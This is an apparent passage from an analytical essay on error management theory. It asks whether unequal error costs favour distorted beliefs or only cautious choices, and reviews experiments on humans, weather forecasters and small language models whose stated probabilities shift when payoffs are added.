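The warning about modern conditions applies even to disease, which threatened human ancestors too, because an evolved alarm for disease would respond to signs that those ancestors could see. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments in which people who had just looked at pictures of germs more readily associated obesity with disease. In others, Canadian participants who had seen such pictures became more negative about admitting immigrants from unfamiliar countries than from familiar ones. A person's weight and nationality don't indicate whether a language model could help that person grow a virus.

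## Whether unequal costs favour false beliefs or only cautious choices

A walker who steps around every long, thin shape in the grass is safe from snakes whether he thinks the shapes are mostly sticks or mostly snakes. McKay and Efferson argue that error management theorists have to decide which belief they are predicting. If they predict only that he steps aside, they are repeating expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Under that theory, a decision maker should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. The new claim would be that selection favoured false beliefs because they lead to cautious choices, and McKay and Efferson think this needs an assumption that error management theorists had left out.

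### Trivial and interesting biases

They call a behavioural bias trivial if someone chooses one option more often than another, such as calling heads on most coin tosses. They call it interesting if someone makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. A man who approaches half the women he meets in a bar has no trivial bias. But if he is George Clooney and nearly all of them would welcome him, he misses many opportunities and gets few rejections, so his interesting bias is extreme. Even if he approached most of the women, he could still miss more opportunities than he got rejections.

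Cognitive biases can also be trivial or interesting. Anyone who thinks one state of the world is more likely than another has a trivial cognitive bias. The dispute is about the interesting kind, which is a systematic departure from Bayesian belief.

Even a rule that makes as few mistakes as possible can have a behavioural bias, making one kind of mistake more often than the other. McKay and Efferson imagine an airport guard who knows that 99% of terrorists dress in a certain way, as do 20% of other people. Suppose a tenth of all passengers were terrorists, which they call a radical overestimate. Only about 35% of the passengers who dress that way would then be terrorists, so the guard would make the fewest mistakes by letting everyone through, and every mistake would be a terrorist he failed to stop. When a danger is rare, most policies produce far more of one mistake than the other, so a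 lopsided record of mistakes is weak evidence about what anyone believes.

### How strong a belief has to be before someone acts

McKay and Efferson's first model has two states of the world and two choices. Applied to a danger, the payoffs are:

| | No danger | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignore it** | Gain b | Lose d |
| **Take precautions** | Lose c | Gain a |

Someone who takes precautions for nothing loses c and also forgoes b, so a false alarm costs b + c. Someone who ignores a real danger loses d and forgoes a, so a miss costs a + d. The cost asymmetry, which they call z, is the second total divided by the first:

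z = (a + d) / (b + c)

If the probability of danger is p, precautions are worthwhile when

p > 1 / (1 + z)

This is the action threshold again. For Nesse's lion, z is 99.

| Cost asymmetry (z) | Belief a perfect maximiser needs | Belief an erratic chooser needs to act 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87% |
| 3 | 25% | 43% |
| 9 | 10% | 17% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.7% |

A perfect maximiser always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The last column is for people whose choices are partly random, especially when the options are close in value. It uses the amount of randomness McKay and Efferson chose for their graph, so someone certain there is no danger still takes precautions about 5% of the time.

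The probability of danger needed to justify caution falls fastest while the asymmetry is small. If a miss goes from being as bad as a false alarm to three times as bad (z = 3), the threshold falls by 25 percentage points, whereas going from 9 times to 99 times lowers it by only nine. McKay and Efferson conclude that a modest asymmetry is usually enough to change behaviour a great deal, which is right for dangers that people think fairly likely. A walker who always puts the chance of a snake between 10% and 50% will step aside every time once z passes 9. But if nobody thinks a danger more than 5% likely, raising z from 1 to 9 doesn't change what a perfect maximiser does, and only much larger ratios can.

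The Clooney example also shows that a person with accurate beliefs can look strange. If Clooney needs only a 1% chance of success to approach a woman, and knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and 98% of them will turn him down.

### Three routes to the same caution

In their second model, McKay and Efferson allow the decision maker to be unsure whether the costs are unequal at all. Let q be the probability that they are. Precautions are then worthwhile when

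p > 1 / (2 + q(z − 1))

Suppose a walker puts the chance of a snake at one in eight, or 12.5%. He has heard that the local snakes may be venomous and puts the chance of that, q, at one half. Meeting a harmless snake is as bad as making a needless detour, and meeting a venomous one is nine times as bad. The formula gives a threshold of one in six, or about 17%, for making the detour, so he walks on.

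He would make the detour if he came to think a snake more than 17% likely, if he came to think a venomous snake more than 13 times as bad as a detour, or if he became more than 75% sure that the snakes were venomous. He could also become more cautious while thinking a snake less likely. If his estimate fell to 10%, but he became certain that the snakes were venomous and thought them 19 times as bad as a detour, his threshold for making the detour would drop to 5%.

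Someone who sees only the detour can't tell which of these things changed. The walker may have judged the chance of a snake accurately but exaggerated how bad a bite would be, which is also a mistake.

Experiments with equal stakes can avoid some of this ambiguity, but McKay and Efferson show that they need careful design. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett asked people to predict whether each attempt to find food in a computer game would succeed, and paid the same amount for every correct prediction. Participants guessed as if successes came in streaks, and kept doing so, although the results were as random as coin tosses. Every way of guessing earned the same amount on average, so a participant who knew that the sequence was random lost nothing by following streaks. The guesses may therefore not reflect a cognitive bias, even though neither mistake was worse than the other.

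McKay and Efferson propose telling people beforehand that there will be exactly 50 successes and 50 failures in random order. After two successes, the chance of a third is 48 in 98, so a Bayesian should predict a failure. Anyone who still expects the streak to continue loses money, which would be convincing evidence that their belief is false.

Efferson and McKay find somewhat better evidence in a 1982 study by Antonia Abbey, in which hidden observers watched men and women talk in pairs. Male observers saw more sexual intent in the women than female observers did. Both groups had watched the same conversations, so at least one group seems to have been biased. But men and women might have held different prior beliefs, justified by their different experiences, and the comparison alone can't show which group was wrong. Efferson and McKay later ran an experiment with the economist Ernst Fehr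 to separate beliefs from choices more directly.

### What could prevent Bayesian belief

A man who thinks every woman is attracted to him will never miss an opportunity, but he will waste a lot of time, and someone with Bayesian beliefs could strike a better balance. The false belief is an advantage only if something prevents people from forming the Bayesian one. McKay and Efferson suggest two possibilities. The first is that the mind might be a general-purpose system in which improving one judgment worsens another, so that the best overall compromise includes some biased judgments. They point out that this conflicts with evolutionary psychology, whose proponents usually describe the mind as a collection of specialised modules. If the modules work independently, selection can improve each one without harming the rest. The second possibility, that Bayesian reasoning needs too much brain tissue,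 is more compatible with a modular mind. McKay and Efferson leave it to others to find out whether either is true.

Johnson and colleagues later listed six constraints that might have favoured biased beliefs:

- **Information.** People can't keep accurate track of how often dangers occur or what mistakes cost, and may not notice their mistakes at all.
- **Processing.** Even with good records, combining them would be taxing and would introduce errors of its own.
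- **Efficiency.** A biased belief might take less energy to produce or maintain.
- **Speed.** It might allow a faster response.
- **Evolvability.** Existing mental machinery might have made a biased belief easier to evolve.
- **The adaptive landscape.** Selection works through small changes that have to help immediately. It can therefore get stuck on a "local peak", a design that every small change would make worse, even though a better design exists.

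Some of these constraints support biased belief better than others. A Bayesian who knows very little has a vague belief rather than an alarmed one, and can still act cautiously by comparing it with a low threshold for action. The need for speed and efficiency favours some kind of shortcut, but that shortcut can be a reflex, such as jumping at every rustle, which requires no belief about snakes.

Limits on processing make a better case for false beliefs. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) quote an old example of Dennett's about an animal that has to decide which rivals it can beat. The animal may do well to believe that it can't beat some rivals it could beat, because the false belief saves it the effort of telling borderline cases apart, and because a lucky blow can upset the result.

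Which traits can evolve, and which local peaks selection gets stuck on, depend on evolutionary history. McKay and Dennett cite the inside-out human retina as a sign that evolution often produces clumsy designs, so it could have produced a distorted belief where a lower threshold for acting would have worked better. Johnson and colleagues give no example of a threat for which that happened. They cite two neuroscience works by Tali Sharot and colleagues as evidence that biases are often cognitive and not merely behavioural, but both works are about optimism. They also quote Kahneman and Tversky's statement that man "is not Bayesian at all". If so, some constraint probably exists, but people who depart from Bayesian belief could err toward complacency as easily as toward alarm.

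A constraint on action could also favour false beliefs. Imagine an animal that can flee only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not, although Nesse's calorie figures imply it should flee at a 1% chance. If it multiplied the odds of danger by 99, it would treat a 1% chance as a 50% chance and flee at exactly the right times, despite its very inaccurate beliefs. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) hold in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that cognitive biases can be optimal, whereas outcome biases, which lie in what an animal does, are suboptimal. Their "outcome bias" seems narrower than McKay and Efferson's behavioural bias, since fleeing from many harmless noises can be the best policy.

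If the threshold can drop to 1%, the same false belief only adds needless flights. This example suggests why Marshall and colleagues want biologists to study how the constraints evolve, since a false belief that makes up for a rigid threshold is useful only while the threshold stays rigid. They add that cognitive biases are hard to study because only the affected individual experiences them.

High stakes can also change what people treat as settled without changing the probability they assign to it. Fox discusses a lottery player who knows from the number of tickets that hers will almost certainly lose, but still doubts that it will. He thinks the prospect of throwing away a winning ticket has raised her standard of evidence. That is plausible, but her estimate of her chances isn't false. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a danger is serious might shift with the stakes in the same way, although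 a stated probability can't do so without becoming less accurate.

### Models of costly thinking and learning

Several formal models show how a well-designed creature can end up with false beliefs, but they support error management theory less than their conclusions suggest.

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) describe decision makers who have to weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits. In one example, someone wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. Many people would pass unless the answer was obvious, which is a cautious choice that involves no false belief.

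Another of their examples does produce false beliefs. A person guesses whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1, using signals that are each right more than half the time. Suppose the signals are right 70% of the time, a correct guess is worth 1, and the effort of reading each signal takes away 0.03. If he has to decide beforehand how many to read, he does best to read three and go with the majority. Reading five would raise his chance of being right from 78% to 84%, but that improvement is worth slightly less than the extra effort. So he ignores later evidence, much like someone who clings to a first impression, and he is wrong 22% of the time.

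However, his mistakes are equally likely in either direction. If one kind of mistake were worse than the other, that would change how many signals he read and how he guessed, but his belief would still be the Bayesian one for the signals he had read. Halpern and Pass therefore explain why a careful person might stop too soon to learn the truth, but not why he would end up alarmed.

*Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) adapts the snake example so that the walker doesn't know how common snakes are. Each day he either crosses the grass and learns whether a snake was there, or takes a detour and learns nothing. De Lara proves that, under the strategy with the best expected results over time, the walker switches from crossing to detouring only after encountering a snake. Once he takes a detour, he never goes back to crossing, because he no longer learns anything that could change his mind.

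Suppose crossing is worthwhile if the chance of a snake is below 15%, and the true chance is 5%. The walker has met one snake in ten crossings. On the next crossing a snake bites him, and his estimate rises to two in eleven, or 18%. If he expects to need the path only a few more times, he stops using it and continues to believe it is more than three times as dangerous as it is.

His belief is false and errs toward alarm, but it isn't a cognitive bias, because his evidence supports an estimate of 18%. The error runs in that direction because De Lara singles out cases where the walker gives up even though the true chance is below the break-even point. A walker gives up only if his estimate has reached that point, so in these cases he must be overestimating the danger. Some of the other paths that walkers abandon at 18% are more dangerous than they think. If the walkers' prior beliefs match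 the real range of paths, the average danger of all the paths abandoned at 18% is 18%. A walker could correct his mistake by watching other people cross.

Other models describe only behaviour. In a 2009 model of superstition by the biologists Kevin Foster and Hannah Kokko, animals hide when they hear a noise. Predators do so much more harm than hiding that selection can favour hiding even when the noise has little or no connection with predators. As Johnson and colleagues explain, Foster and Kokko assumed nothing about what the animals believe, so their result applies even to bacteria. In an extended version, animals that can't assign a separate probability to every pair of events can do best by lumping meaningless associations together with real ones. Even with this constraint, the model predicts a cautious act without specifying what the animal thinks.

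Johnson's 2011 model with James Fowler includes false beliefs, though about one's own strength. In one version, overconfidence spreads when the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of fighting for it. Johnson and colleagues report that overconfident individuals behave just like rational ones who have full information and add a fixed allowance for risk to every decision. The false belief is useful because it produces the same behaviour with much less information. Marshall and colleagues think explanations of this kind still lack crucial elements. Overconfidence also makes its holder bolder rather than more cautious.

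Another explanation of pessimism doesn't rely on constraints. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that many apparent biases come from rules that suit a changing world. When conditions vary between generations, poor years have the strongest effect on which lineages survive. Suppose risk-takers leave 3 offspring each in a good year and 0.25 in a poor one, while cautious animals leave 1.5 and 1. The risk-takers have more offspring on average, but over one good year and one poor year their numbers shrink by a quarter, while those of the cautious animals grow by half.

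Selection can therefore favour animals that behave as if conditions were worse than they are. Fawcett and colleagues make no claim about the psychology behind this behaviour, so this is another example of cautious behaviour. They note that selection can favour optimistic behaviour if good and poor conditions persist in different places for several generations.

### False beliefs that help directly

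McKay and Dennett set out to find false beliefs that natural selection favoured in their own right. They exclude any case in which a cautious policy would explain the behaviour just as well. For example, people look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure that no car is coming. If they had to bet their lives on whether there was a car, they might well bet that there wasn't. Both mistakes would be equally fatal in that bet, so their choice would show what they actually believe. McKay and Dennett suspect that many supposed overestimates, such as of the risk that food is contaminated or a stranger is hostile, are cautious policies too.

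In other cases, people feel fear without believing they are in danger. Some people tremble on the glass-floored walkway over the Grand Canyon even though they know it will hold them. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this kind of automatic, belief-like state an "alief". It can strongly affect behaviour while the person's considered judgment remains accurate.

McKay and Dennett also doubt that a mind could go on misleading itself for long. People who wear lenses that turn their view upside down make serious mistakes at first, but adjust within days. An alarm clock that ran ten minutes fast would help its owner only until he noticed. An exaggerated sense of danger should therefore last only where the rest of the brain can't learn to discount it. They also don't count a false alarm as a benefit just because the system that produced it is the best available. They write that a smoke detector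 that caught every fire and never went off by mistake "would be the one to purchase" if someone sold it.

Only positive illusions, meaning unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's prospects or one's family, pass McKay and Dennett's test. They cite research from the late 1980s on gay men with AIDS, in which those who realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months earlier than those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and self-reported health. Some of the men may have sensed a decline that these measures missed, so the study doesn't prove that denial prolonged anyone's life. But it illustrates how a false belief could have a benefit that a cautious policy could not, because hope might protect health by calming the body's response to stress, whatever the person decides to do. An exaggerated belief in danger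 would be more likely to prolong that response, which McKay and Dennett note can damage health.

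## What experiments show about beliefs and choices under unequal costs

Most experiments on unequal costs record people's choices or their beliefs, but not both. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tried to separate the two by independently varying the money at stake and wording meant to trigger an evolved bias.

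### Guessing the colour of an urn

The experiment involved 670 people at the University of Zurich, in groups of about 35. One person in each group rolled a die out of sight of the others. The urn was red if the die showed a 1 or 2 and blue otherwise, so red had a one-in-three chance. Everyone else then got a private hint that was right 60% of the time, and guessed the colour. Each group played five times, which produced 100 sequences of guesses.

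In some groups, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. In others, the stakes rose to 6 francs when the urn was red. Missing a red urn then cost 12 francs (losing 6 instead of winning 6), while guessing red when the urn was blue still cost 6. This 2:1 cost asymmetry raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. People missed fewer red urns but made many more false alarms, guessing red when the urn was blue.

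People with accurate beliefs would show a jump of about this size. The Bayesian belief that the urn is red is 43% after a red hint and 25% after a blue one. With equal stakes the action threshold is 50%, so a person who wants to earn as much as possible should ignore the hint and always guess blue. With unequal stakes the threshold falls to 33%, so the same person should follow the hint, which is red about 47% of the time. The predicted rise in red guesses for someone guessing alone is therefore 47 percentage points, and the actual rise was 42 points.

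Both observed shares were higher than predicted, and it isn't possible to tell why from the experiment. The extra red guesses might have come from carelessness, copying other people or an exaggerated belief in red. Efferson and colleagues measured only choices and never asked anyone for a probability. The question on the screen, in their translation from the German, was "What do you think, which urn was selected". Although it was worded as a question about belief, the answer was a bet, made with the odds of the die on the same screen. The answers therefore don't show that higher stakes persuaded most people that the urn was red.

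The wording was meant to trigger hyperactive agency detection, a supposed tendency to suspect that an unseen person or being is behind events. The theory is that overlooking a hidden enemy did ancestral humans more harm than imagining one. Some groups read that the experimenters would "reward" or "punish" them if the urn was red, while others read only that their income would rise or fall. If the wording had triggered the bias, people should have guessed red more often.

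The change of wording had no detectable effect. Among people guessing alone for equal stakes, the estimated difference was under 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 21 points fewer red guesses to 6.5 points more. Efferson and colleagues accept that people may have the bias and that the wording may have failed to activate it. Changing a verb is a much weaker cue than a hidden enemy, so this result is weak evidence against the bias. The money changed behaviour a great deal, and explaining that effect requires no evolved psychology beyond a general ability to weigh gains and losses.

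In some groups, members could also see the guesses others had already made. With unequal stakes, the odds and the payoffs balanced each other, so a few early guesses could sway everyone who guessed later. Guesses were more uniform in these groups than in groups whose members guessed in private, and some of these groups settled on the wrong colour. In the accompanying model, this can happen even if every member reads the evidence without bias.

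### When evidence corrects a biased reader

The model also covers people who misread evidence. For example, a person might receive a long series of signals about a danger that doesn't exist. She thinks each signal is right 60% of the time and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. If she read the signals accurately, 40% of them would look like signs of danger. But a bias she doesn't know about makes her read some of the reassuring signals as signs of danger too.

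Let p be her current belief in the danger, q the accuracy she attributes to the signals, and α the share of signals that her bias turns from reassuring to alarming. Efferson and colleagues prove that her belief will, on average, rise with the next signal if

p < α / (2q − 1)

The denominator is the difference between how often she would expect alarming signals if the danger were real (60%) and if it were not (40%). Her belief rises on average whenever alarming signals arrive more often than she expected given that belief.

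| Signals the bias turns alarming (α) | Signals that look alarming | Belief rises on average if it is below | After very many signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | Never rises | She reaches the truth |
| 5% | 45% | 25% | She reaches the truth |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | She never settles |
| 15% | 55% | 75% | She is sure of the danger |
| 20% | 60% | 100% | She is sure of the danger |

In the bottom row the signals look exactly as they would if the danger were real, so no amount of evidence can help her.

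The last column isn't from Efferson and colleagues, who write that bias always prevents beliefs from getting arbitrarily close to the truth. This seems to be a mistake, because their formula describes the average belief after one more signal, which can rise even while most readers' beliefs fall. Suppose there is no danger, but a reader puts the chance of it at 1%. She thinks signals are 90% accurate, and her bias makes her misread a tenth of them as alarming. An alarming signal, which she sees a fifth of the time, raises her belief to 8.3%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 0.1%. Her belief therefore rises to about 1.8% on average, as the formula predicts. But four in five signals are reassuring, and after a typical run of ten her belief has fallen to about one in 50 million.

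If all signals are equally strong, a biased reader ends up convinced of a nonexistent danger only when more than half of the signals look alarming to her. This supports Efferson and colleagues' main conclusion, that a bias has to be fairly strong to keep leading people away from the truth. But that conclusion depends on a steady supply of independent evidence. After only ten signals, the reader in the 5% row has a 26% chance of being more worried than when she started, compared with 17% for someone who reads the signals accurately. Evidence about epidemics caused with the help of AI is scarce, so a mild bias about them could last a long time.

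In the simulations with unequal costs, many decision makers chose the safer option while believing the danger was unlikely. Their choices and beliefs matched only when the two errors were equally costly.

### Approaching sounds

Some of the best evidence for distorted perception comes from hearing. Haselton and Nettle cite experiments by the psychologist John Neuhoff, whose listeners judged that a tone growing louder had changed more than a tone fading by the same amount. They also judged approaching sounds to be closer than receding ones at the same distance. Neuhoff's explanation is that it is safer to be ready too early than too late.

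These experiments compared what listeners perceived with the true loudness and distance. The listeners had nothing to dodge, so caution doesn't explain their answers. That makes the results much better evidence of distorted perception than a record of people jumping out of the way. But hearing has to work in a fraction of a second, and McKay and Efferson allow that a biased shortcut can be useful under that kind of constraint.

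### Men's estimates of women's sexual interest

Error management theorists have done much of their work on courtship, where the evidence has weakened over time. In *The Misperception of Sexual Interest*, 199 people briefly met strangers of the opposite sex. The results strongly supported the prediction that women would underestimate men's interest. Men who preferred short-term relationships or rated themselves as more attractive were more likely to overestimate women's interest.

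Studies like this measure beliefs, since they ask people how interested someone else is. To tell whether those beliefs are accurate, researchers usually rely on what the women report about themselves, and a woman may not want to tell a psychologist how interested she was. Perilloux and Kurzban (2015), in *Do Men Overperceive Women’s Sexual Interest?*, found the usual gap between men's ratings and women's. Men kept to their ratings when they had an incentive to tell the truth, so they apparently believed them. But women thought that other women understated their intentions in such surveys. The women could be wrong about one another, but if they are right, men's ratings may be roughly accurate. Perilloux and Kurzban suggest that men might then manage their errors "through biased behavior rather than biased beliefs". For example, a man could pursue women who he knows are probably not interested,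 like George Clooney in McKay and Efferson's example.

Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2019), in *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest*, looked for other explanations of the gap. They arranged 3,850 three-minute meetings among 1,226 psychology students, who then rated their own interest in each partner and guessed the partner's interest in them, both on a seven-point scale. For partners who reported the same interest, men guessed 0.44 points higher than women. The difference fell to a statistically insignificant 0.03 points when they controlled for the guesser's own interest in the partner, openness to casual sex and self-rated attractiveness.

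A person's own interest was by far the best predictor of how interested they thought their partner was. An increase of one standard deviation in it went with a guess 0.54 points higher, compared with 0.08 points for the same increase in the partner's reported interest. People seem to have largely projected their own feelings onto the stranger opposite them. Men were more interested on average, so they guessed that their partners were more interested too.

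Lee and colleagues think this challenges the idea that natural selection gave men a specialised bias. The challenge is real, but perhaps less severe than they suggest. Selection could have made men overestimate interest by making them project their own, so accounting for projection would remove the difference between the sexes without refuting the theory. Lee and colleagues also say that people who want short-term relationships may do well to overestimate interest, whatever their sex. But if everyone projects, and men have more interest to project, explaining the gap no longer requires a mechanism that responds to how harmful each kind of error is.

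*New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought* (Dolan, 2021) reports on a study that found no evidence that men overestimate women's sexual interest and suggested that flawed methods might have produced the earlier results. The leading example of an evolved cognitive bias may not be a bias at all, so there is reason to be cautious about extending the theory to judgments that nobody has tested.

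### Belief in warnings

Claims about danger are closer to what a risk assessor evaluates. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) argue that ignoring a true warning was usually worse for ancestral humans than heeding a false one. They see no such consistent asymmetry for claims about opportunities, so they predict that people believe warnings more readily.

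The researchers took ten facts and wrote two versions of each, one emphasising a hazard and the other a benefit. For example, one version might give the percentage of people harmed in some activity, and the other the percentage who enjoy it unharmed. Volunteers read one version of each fact, presented as a news excerpt, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was to be true.

| | Hazard version | Benefit version |
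|---|---|---|
| First study (202 people) | 4.74 | 4.34 |
| Second study (977 people) | 4.59 | 4.16 |

The difference is moderate and remained whichever single statement Fessler and colleagues left out. It concerns belief rather than action, since the volunteers had nothing to gain or lose by their answers.

However, it doesn't show that people overestimate hazards. The statements restated facts, so the people who put more trust in the hazard version were closer to the truth. The two versions also may not deserve equal trust. Fessler and colleagues point out that mentioning a harm gives a warning while mentioning a benefit offers a tip, and a listener can reasonably treat these differently. A reader who thinks advertisers plant good news more often than anyone plants bad news would trust the hazard version more without being biased.

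In the second study, people who saw the world as dangerous put slightly more trust in the hazard statements, but not in the benefit statements. The relationship was very weak (standardised coefficient 0.08), and which caused which is unclear, because trusting warnings could also make the world seem dangerous.

Fessler and colleagues then looked at which claims circulate. Readers who didn't know the hypothesis classified 220 urban legends from the internet and found hazards about three times as often as benefits. In 219 supernatural beliefs from cultures around the world, hazards were about one and a half times as common as benefits. These counts don't show how much of the difference comes from credulity and how much from frightening stories being easier to remember and more tempting to repeat. Either way, someone who judges a risk by the stories in circulation would start from a sample skewed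 toward hazards, even if they weighed each story fairly.

### Estimating a probability in plain view

In a better test, people estimate a probability that they can check against something in front of them. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, showed people a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells. Each cell represented a tree in an orchard, and one colour marked the trees with bad apples. People had to estimate the chance that a farmer's young daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose a tree at random. Some read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and others that they were only sour, but everyone saw the same grids.

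Those who read about poison gave higher estimates, though only by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The gap appeared in three separate samples, the last of which used different colours and proportions, and it appeared whether bad trees were rare, common or nearly everywhere. Since the grids were identical, at least one group must have been wrong on average.

Harris and colleagues suspected that people were guarding against a costly underestimate, which makes sense only if someone might act on the estimate. To test this, they ran a version in which the apples were always poisonous. Some participants read that the farmer had asked for their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which might itself hurt his daughter. Others read that he could do nothing more. Estimates were higher when the farmer still had a decision to make, except where nearly all the trees were poisonous.

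A similar experiment involved debris from military training flights, which could land on a crowded town or on empty wasteland. People gave higher estimates for the town than for the wasteland when the air force was asking for advice on where to train, but not when it had no other site. This second result is less secure because the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

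If fear had distorted how people saw the grid, it should have done so whether or not the farmer could act. The estimates look more like advice, raised by people who wanted the farmer to build the fence. Harris and colleagues measured stated probabilities and didn't pay for accuracy, so some participants may have privately believed a lower figure. The experiment is the nearest laboratory equivalent to an expert giving a government a probability, knowing how it will be used. It suggests that such experts may raise the number as a precaution without saying so.

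Evidence from the same kind of display gives less support to error management theory's prediction of optimism. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports an experiment, designed to avoid the flaws of the standard method, that found no sign that people rate their own prospects as better than other people's.

### Weather forecasters

Professionals make a similar mistake even when they have the correct probability in writing. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports two studies of 363 forecasters and other weather professionals in Southeast Asia. Each scenario gave them the numerical likelihood of a bad-weather impact, and they issued a warning by choosing a cell in the World Meteorological Organization's risk matrix, which has four likelihood rows and four severity columns.

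The rows represent likelihood and the columns severity, so two equally likely impacts belong in the same row. Forecasters nevertheless tended to choose a higher row for the more severe impact. This effect appeared in the Philippines but not Indonesia in the first study, and in Indonesia and Vietnam but not Malaysia or the Philippines in the second. In every country, though, forecasters who chose a more severe column also tended to choose a higher row.

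Later information didn't always undo the effect. In some scenarios, forecasters issued one warning three days ahead and another the day before, when the expected damage was less severe. Indonesian and Vietnamese forecasters still gave a higher likelihood in the second warning if the first had concerned severe damage. When forecasters translated warnings from the matrix back into percentages, they also tended to give higher figures for more severe impacts. The writer and the reader of a warning could therefore each exaggerate the likelihood.

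Most forecasters didn't endorse the practice. When the researchers described it and asked them to choose, between 17% and 32% in each country preferred it to keeping the likelihood the same. The researchers think the forecasters were probably unaware of what they were doing, but call the evidence for this preliminary.

These studies gave forecasters the probability in each scenario and measured what they communicated, so the findings are not evidence of a false belief about the weather. They do show that people may not report likelihood and severity independently, even when a form has a separate box for each.

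### Language models

Language models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can ask a model for a probability, then ask again with the payoffs added and the model's memory of its first answer removed. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) reports this test on six small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

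One case describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of their courses. Given only this evidence, the model first estimates the chance that the student will drop out, and Yamin and colleagues average five such estimates. In a new conversation, the model is given the same evidence and two costs, 100 for unnecessary academic support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out. It must state a probability again and decide whether to intervene, which is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 9.1%.

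Yamin and colleagues used 200 cases, on subjects from finance and medicine to equipment failure. They combined each case with five cost ratios, from 10:1 to 1:10, and presented the payoffs in eight ways, such as a bet, an insurance policy or a plain ratio. They recorded how far the models' stated probabilities moved once the payoffs appeared, and how often a decision contradicted the probability in the same answer. They then trained the models on examples that paired a model's own original probability with the decision that followed from it.

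| Short answers, without written reasoning | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in stated probability, beyond random variation | 16 to 24 points | 2 to 12 points |
| Decisions that contradict the stated probability | About 25% to 50% | 16% to 43% for unfamiliar kinds of payoff, less for familiar ones |
| Correctly identifying whether a cost is missing, and which | 11% to 43% | 85% to 99.7% |

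(The last row comes from a separate task, with its own training, in which half the cases left out one or both costs.)

These models changed their stated beliefs when only the payoffs and their presentation changed. Yamin and colleagues measured the size of each shift but not its direction, so the models may have moved toward the safer error, as error management theory would predict, away from it, or in no consistent direction. Some of the shift may also have come from the mention of bets and insurance rather than from the costs.

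Asking the models to reason in writing improved their decisions more than their beliefs. Before any training, the three most coherent models contradicted their stated probabilities in only 5% to 8% of decisions when they wrote out their reasoning. But across the six models, the payoffs still shifted stated probabilities by 10 to 27 points when the models wrote out their reasoning or saw a worked example. A model can therefore apply the costs correctly to a probability that the payoffs have already distorted.

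The effects of training carried over unevenly to new material. On subjects the models hadn't trained on, their decisions were almost as coherent as on familiar ones, but their stated probabilities shifted two to three times as much. When the payoffs were presented in new ways, beliefs stayed stable but decisions got worse. Someone who trained a model on student dropouts and loan defaults would therefore need to check that its probabilities stayed stable when the subject was a biological threat.

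All six models are small, and Yamin and colleagues note that earlier tests found frontier models imperfect but fairly coherent. The training is also meant only to make the models consistent. Its targets come from the probabilities each model gave before seeing any payoffs, so a model that overestimated a danger then would learn to keep overestimating it by the same amount.

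## Whether institutions share the limits that make biased belief useful

An evolved fear can be useful to the person who has it without being reasonable to believe. Boudry and colleagues think that defenders of biased belief often miss this. They use the term "locus shift" for the mistake of crediting a person for how well natural selection designed one of their habits of mind.

Superstition is one of Boudry and colleagues' examples. Overlooking a real cause may have done human ancestors more harm than believing in an imaginary one, in which case natural selection would have built minds that see too many causes. Someone who thinks that black cats bring bad luck may have inherited such a mind. Even if the design is excellent, she doesn't know about it, couldn't offer it as a reason and has no evidence that black cats bring bad luck. A driver who wears a seat belt makes the same trade-off,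 but has weighed the two errors and can explain the choice. Boudry and colleagues therefore call the driver rational and the superstitious person irrational.

Boudry and colleagues don't expect people to understand everything they do. A baseball fielder catches a high ball by running so that his angle of gaze stays constant, usually without knowing it, and they consider him neither rational nor irrational. Other rules of thumb can be more deliberate. When people have to guess which of two cities is larger, many choose the one whose name they recognise. Some can explain why this tends to work and will drop the rule when they have good reason to, and Boudry and colleagues count them as rational. An institution that holds meetings and writes reports is hardly acting on instinct like the fielder, so it should also be able to explain why its rules tend to work and drop them when it has good reason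 to.

A habit of thought also isn't justified just because it once worked. The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a roulette number is due because it hasn't come up lately. He points out that outside casinos, many things really are due, such as sunshine after five days of rain. Boudry and colleagues reply that our world includes casinos. A gambler who has learned how the wheel works has enough evidence to ignore the feeling that a number is due, and many experienced gamblers do ignore it, although they still have it.

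Boudry and colleagues do accept a defence based on what a person knew at the time. Patients usually see a doctor because they have symptoms, so a disease is more common among them than in the general population. Doctors who take this into account when they interpret a test may be right, although psychologists have accused them of forgetting how rare the disease is. A safety team might likewise be right to think a flagged account is fairly likely to be malicious even if hardly any users are, because flagged accounts aren't a random sample.

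### When simple rules beat calculation

On the rival view, institutions should estimate the probability and the loss separately. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, doubts that this is always possible. He founded ecological rationality, a research programme that studies when simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, work well.

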